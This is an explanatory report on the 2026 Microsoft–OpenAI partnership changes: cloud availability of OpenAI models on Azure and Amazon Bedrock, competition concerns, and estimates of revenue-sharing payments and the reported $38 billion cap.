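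The GPT-5.6 models became generally available on Azure on July 9. On August 17, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) announced support for them on more of AWS's interfaces, including Chat Completions. Chat Completions is the standard example of a stateless API, which Microsoft and OpenAI had reserved for Azure six months earlier. A week after the announcement, AWS put two of the three models in GovCloud, its cloud for the US public sector (AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026)).

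GPT-6 Astra is the best test of Azure's priority so far, and Azure's lead, if it had one, was small. Microsoft began offering the model on September 3 through a limited access program and planned to add more participating customers over several days. Info-Tech Research Group (2026) reported that the model reached Azure, Bedrock and OpenAI's own API the same day in a staged rollout. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates general availability there to September 8. Microsoft later retitled its launch post to announce general availability on Azure and last edited it on September 14, so Amazon may have been first to make the model generally available.

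This is not necessarily a breach, because the companies have not said how long a head start "first" requires or whether a limited release counts. Microsoft was quick again with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which became generally available in Foundry on November 17. It advertised them as ready for business use "from day one" (Microsoft, 2026).

Oracle's offer is more limited. In June OpenAI (2026) said that Oracle customers would soon be able to spend their existing cloud credits on its models and its coding agent, Codex. Oracle sells them through its marketplace and promotes the arrangement as a simpler way to buy them. Oracle bills the customer, but the models may still run where they did before.

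Neither company appears to have announced any further change to the April terms.

### Why both companies agreed

OpenAI's motive was access to customers. In a memo that leaked in April 2026, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had also "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are." Dresser described demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering," according to Windows Central. In public, Dresser called the new agreement "a big milestone" in a post quoted in W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms*.

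The memo was presumably meant to encourage OpenAI's staff, so its account of demand may be exaggerated. The underlying complaint is believable, because a company that keeps its data and security controls on AWS has good reasons not to adopt Azure for one supplier's models, and Anthropic was already selling through several clouds. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that OpenAI needed to move beyond one cloud as its rivals expanded across several.

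Microsoft's official explanation was that the new terms gave both companies flexibility and certainty. Two days later, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that technology from its partnerships was "free to us for a long time" and helped its profit margins. She also expected Azure's capacity shortage to last at least through 2026, which gave Microsoft less reason to insist on hosting every OpenAI request. By then, Microsoft was also marketing Foundry on its range of models, a selling point that didn't require Azure to be the only cloud offering OpenAI's.

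Investors were less impressed. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the day of the announcement, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly.

### The competition objection

Critics had argued that the partnership gave Microsoft too much control over a leading AI developer. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for rivals to get computing power and skilled workers, make it more expensive for AI developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. The report did not accuse Microsoft of breaking the law.

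In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in federal court in California. They alleged that Microsoft had used its exclusive computing deal to restrict OpenAI's supply, which kept ChatGPT's prices high and its quality low. Microsoft replied that the partnership promotes competition and innovation. The current status of the case is unclear.

The suit concerns computing power. From January 2025, OpenAI was free to buy it elsewhere, subject to Microsoft's right of first refusal. The suit's case is therefore strongest for the previous two years, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to add capacity elsewhere. The later changes cannot undo any harm from that period, but they weaken the case for a court order to open up the relationship. Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, thought the April agreement should help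 "distract regulators" worried about lock-in.

Having more sellers has not yet lowered the models' list prices. GPT-6 Astra launched on Azure at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for shorter prompts, the same starting prices as OpenAI's own API. Azure charged 10% more to keep processing within the United States. Large customers may negotiate unpublished discounts, and they can now use a competing offer from Amazon as leverage. Switching may still be difficult for a customer that has built its agents around one cloud's tools. Alastair Woolcock, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO Dive that dependence was moving from the cloud to the systems that control workflows, data and agents.

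## How Microsoft and OpenAI share the revenue

GPT-6 Astra has the same starting list price on Azure as on OpenAI's own API, but Microsoft and OpenAI divide the revenue very differently depending on which of them makes the sale. They changed the split in April 2026.

Three kinds of payment have passed between them:

- OpenAI's revenue share: OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its own sales, including ChatGPT subscriptions and the direct API.
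- Microsoft's revenue share: until April 2026, Microsoft paid OpenAI a percentage of its sales from Azure OpenAI Service and, reportedly, from its search engine Bing.
- Computing bills: OpenAI pays Microsoft for the Azure machines that train and run its models.

The computing bills depend on how many machines OpenAI uses. A person who uses ChatGPT for free adds to those bills but not to OpenAI's revenue share, because the revenue shares depend on sales.

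### What the companies have confirmed

Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in April 2026 that Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap," as Microsoft put it. They did not publish the percentage or the cap.

The usual figure of 20% comes from press reports. The Verge, as quoted in Ed Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, reported that Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT and the API, and paid OpenAI 20% of its own revenue from Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft also billed OpenAI for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Several outlets have reported the same rate, so it is probably right, and the calculations below assume it.

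The Bing terms are less clear. TechCrunch reported that Microsoft also sent OpenAI roughly 20% of its revenue from Bing, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. The 20% can't apply to all of Bing's revenue, and presumably applied only to the part that Microsoft attributed to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026 gives search advertising revenue, most of which presumably comes from Bing, as $12.3 billion in the year to June 2024. Twenty percent of that would be about $2.5 billion, or two-thirds of everything OpenAI reportedly earned in 2024.

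### Where $100 goes

Suppose the insurer spends $100 on an OpenAI model to summarize its claim letters. At the reported 20% rate, the companies would divide the money like this:

| Where the insurer buys | Before the April 2026 agreement | Since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI Service | $80 to Microsoft, $20 to OpenAI | $100 to Microsoft |
| OpenAI's direct API | $80 to OpenAI, $20 to Microsoft | The same through 2030, unless OpenAI reaches the cap first |
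| Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's main models not sold there | Microsoft probably gets a share, but the amount is unclear |

Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in exchange for keeping all the revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

These amounts are revenue before the cost of running the model. Microsoft pays that cost on an Azure sale. On a direct sale, OpenAI pays it out of its $80, and if the request runs on Azure, some of that money also goes to Microsoft.

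The April terms give each company a stronger reason to want the sale for itself. OpenAI used to get $20 from a $100 Azure sale and now gets nothing. Microsoft now keeps the full $100 but bears the cost of serving the customer. If the customer buys directly from OpenAI, Microsoft gets $20 without that cost. Ignoring any profit on computing it sells to OpenAI, Microsoft earns more from the Azure sale if running the model costs it less than $80. Before April, the cost had to be below $60.

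Microsoft probably earns a share of the revenue when a customer buys an OpenAI model through Amazon, its biggest competitor. In a February 2026 statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the revenue share had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. In April, they agreed that OpenAI could serve its products on any cloud and kept the revenue share percentage the same, but they did not say whether the share still covered sales through other clouds.

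How much Microsoft earns depends on whether its 20% share applies to OpenAI's receipts or to the full price. For example, if Amazon kept $30 of the insurer's $100 and passed $70 to OpenAI, Microsoft would get $14 in the first case and $20 in the second. The companies have not said which method they use.

### The leaked payments

The best evidence of the amounts paid comes from Zitron, a newsletter writer and critic of the AI industry, who reported figures from internal documents. According to these documents, Microsoft received $493.8 million in revenue share from OpenAI in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times, whose reporter had discussed the data with Zitron before publication.

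The payments looked too small to be 20% of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, $493.8 million would mean revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2024, but news reports had put it at $3.7 billion. Zitron could not reconcile the figures and suggested that OpenAI might be measuring its revenue creatively.

A simpler explanation, which TechCrunch offered and The Decoder relayed, is that the leaked figures show what Microsoft had left after subtracting the revenue share it owed OpenAI. Neither company has confirmed this, but it would explain why the payments were so low.

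It also allows an estimate of Microsoft's sales from Azure OpenAI Service and Bing. At 20%, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $740 million on revenue of $3.7 billion. If Microsoft received only $494 million, it must have owed OpenAI the other $246 million, which would be 20% of roughly $1.2 billion in sales.

The estimate of Microsoft's sales is lower if the $3.7 billion already included Microsoft's payment to OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI's own sales were less than $3.7 billion, and it owed Microsoft less than $740 million. If *M* is Microsoft's payment in millions of dollars, the net amount is 0.2 × (3,700 − *M*) − *M* = 494. *M* is then about 205, which implies that Microsoft's sales were about $1.0 billion.

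The same method works for the first half of 2025, for which The Information reported OpenAI revenue of $4.3 billion:

| | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported revenue | $3.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 20% of that revenue | $740 million | $860 million |
| Leaked net payment to Microsoft | $494 million | $455 million |
| Estimated Azure OpenAI and Bing sales | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
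| Estimate if OpenAI's revenue includes Microsoft's payment | $1.0 billion | $1.7 billion |

These estimates are sensitive to errors in the reported revenue. If OpenAI's 2024 revenue was really $3.6 billion, the $1.2 billion estimate falls by $100 million. The estimates would also be too high if some of OpenAI's sales were exempt from the revenue share. In 2024, The Information described Microsoft as taking a cut of "some of" OpenAI's direct sales.

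That article does support the lower estimate for 2024. It reported that 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month or quarter projected over a full year) of $3.4 billion came from its share of Azure OpenAI sales, so at least that revenue figure included Microsoft's payment. Five percent of $3.4 billion is $170 million, which at a 20% rate implies Azure OpenAI sales of about $850 million a year in mid-2024. Because the business was growing fast, this fits a full-year total of around $1 billion reasonably well.

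OpenAI has not always counted its revenue this way. The $10 billion in annual recurring revenue it reported to CNBC in June 2025 excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft.

### Slower payments, then a cap

In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, but would make the payments "over a longer period of time." They did not publish a schedule. The wording suggests that OpenAI still owed the same percentage of each sale but could pay some of it later, leaving it more cash in the short term.

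The October terms were risky for both companies. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027, Microsoft's share would have ended just as OpenAI's technology became much more valuable. If the panel had never verified it, OpenAI might have had to pay 20% of its revenue indefinitely. The April 2026 agreement removed both risks by setting an end date and a maximum for the payments.

The Information reported in May 2026 that this maximum is $38 billion, citing a person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure (Palyekar, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*). At a 20% rate, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. After that, Microsoft would get nothing from a $100 direct sale, even if OpenAI reached the cap well before the end of 2030.

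Without the cap, OpenAI could have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030, according to The Information, which put the saving at $97 billion. At a 20% share, OpenAI would owe $135 billion on revenue of $675 billion. It would reach the cap after earning 28% of that revenue.

OpenAI saves less if it grows more slowly:

| OpenAI's revenue through 2030 | 20% share without a cap | Saving from a $38 billion cap |
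|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $30 billion | None |
| $300 billion | $60 billion | $22 billion |
| $675 billion | $135 billion | $97 billion |

The table assumes that the cap and the revenue cover the same period. The companies have not said whether payments from before April 2026 count toward the cap.

Microsoft's loss would be smaller than OpenAI's saving, because Microsoft also stopped paying its own revenue share. But to offset a $97 billion loss this way, Microsoft would need about $485 billion in sales from Azure OpenAI Service and Bing through 2030. Its estimated sales from the two were around $1 billion in 2024. The changes to the revenue shares favor OpenAI by a wide margin if it grows as fast as the highest figure assumes, but they favor Microsoft if OpenAI's revenue stays below $190 billion, because Microsoft would collect its full 20% and pay OpenAI no share in return.

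The cap may also help OpenAI sell shares to the public. The Information reported that it could strengthen the company's long-term pitch to investors, who would otherwise have to subtract a fifth of its revenue for years.

### Azure was the smaller sales channel

The available evidence suggests that businesses did not buy OpenAI's models mainly through Azure, despite Microsoft's exclusivity. Most people The Information spoke to in 2024 had assumed that Microsoft was a critical contributor to OpenAI's sales.

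The Information reported that OpenAI's direct API had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by March 2024, three times its level in mid-2023. Azure OpenAI Service reached $1 billion only later that year, so the direct API had apparently overtaken it, even though Microsoft had a much larger sales force and existing contracts with many of the likely customers.

A comparison over a longer period gave the same result. In 2026, The Information reported that businesses had bought more access to the models from OpenAI than from Microsoft during the three years when Microsoft was the only cloud company selling them. The opening of the article does not give the size of the gap.

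 The direction is clear enough without it, since both comparisons favor OpenAI.

Microsoft earned money even when customers bought directly from OpenAI, because OpenAI paid it a share of revenue and also paid for the Azure computing on which requests to the direct API had to run.

The computing bills were much larger. By Zitron's figures, OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on Azure inference in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 amount is more than three times the estimated sales of Azure OpenAI Service and Bing that year, and slightly more than OpenAI's entire reported revenue. Earlier reports had put OpenAI's 2024 inference costs at $2 billion, and nobody has publicly explained the difference.

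TechCrunch reported that credits from Microsoft covered much of OpenAI's cost of training new models, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash.

Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion in October 2025. Little of that value has appeared in Microsoft's profits. Its annual report shows a net gain of $6.5 billion from its OpenAI investments in fiscal 2026, after losses of $4.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the two previous years. Over the three years, the net gain was $0.2 billion.

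The Information estimated in 2026 that Microsoft had generated more than $30 billion in revenue from OpenAI's technology and spending, over twice the $13 billion it had invested. The $30 billion is revenue before subtracting the cost of the data centers Microsoft had to build and run to earn it.

### What Microsoft's OpenAI revenue includes

*Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in fiscal 2026, which ended in June. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, reports that it recorded $10 billion from July to September 2026.

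Both figures cover money that comes from OpenAI, mainly for computing and as revenue share, and exclude what Microsoft earns by reselling OpenAI's models. When the insurer buys $100 of model use on Azure, the sale is not counted because the money comes from the insurer. If the insurer switched to OpenAI's direct API, Microsoft would lose the $100 sale, but its revenue from OpenAI would rise by about $20, plus any computing that OpenAI bought from Azure to serve the insurer. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI can therefore rise while Azure OpenAI sales fall.

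Most of the $24.1 billion was probably for computing. In July to September 2025, the first quarter of that fiscal year, Zitron's documents show $3.65 billion for inference, nearly nine times the $411 million in revenue share, before counting any spending on training. The ratio may have changed later in the year, especially once Microsoft had no revenue share of its own to subtract.

OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Prior. Some of this could be revenue share that OpenAI had postponed under the October 2025 terms. But the total equals about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI for the year, so ordinary delays between billing and payment could also explain it.

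The figures are a better measure of how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI as a customer. The $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's revenue for the year. The $10 billion was about 11% of its revenue for the quarter, which was $92.3 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). OpenAI brought in more that quarter than either Xbox or Microsoft's search and advertising business.

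Microsoft does not list Azure OpenAI Service separately in the revenue breakdown in its annual report. It counts its cloud business under "server products and cloud services," which had revenue of $129.4 billion in fiscal 2026.

In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that its AI business had passed $37 billion in annualized revenue. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). If that percentage refers to payments from OpenAI and also held in April, about $11 billion a year came from other sources. That amount covers Azure OpenAI Service and Microsoft's other AI products, presumably including Copilot, so the service's own sales were probably well below $11 billion.
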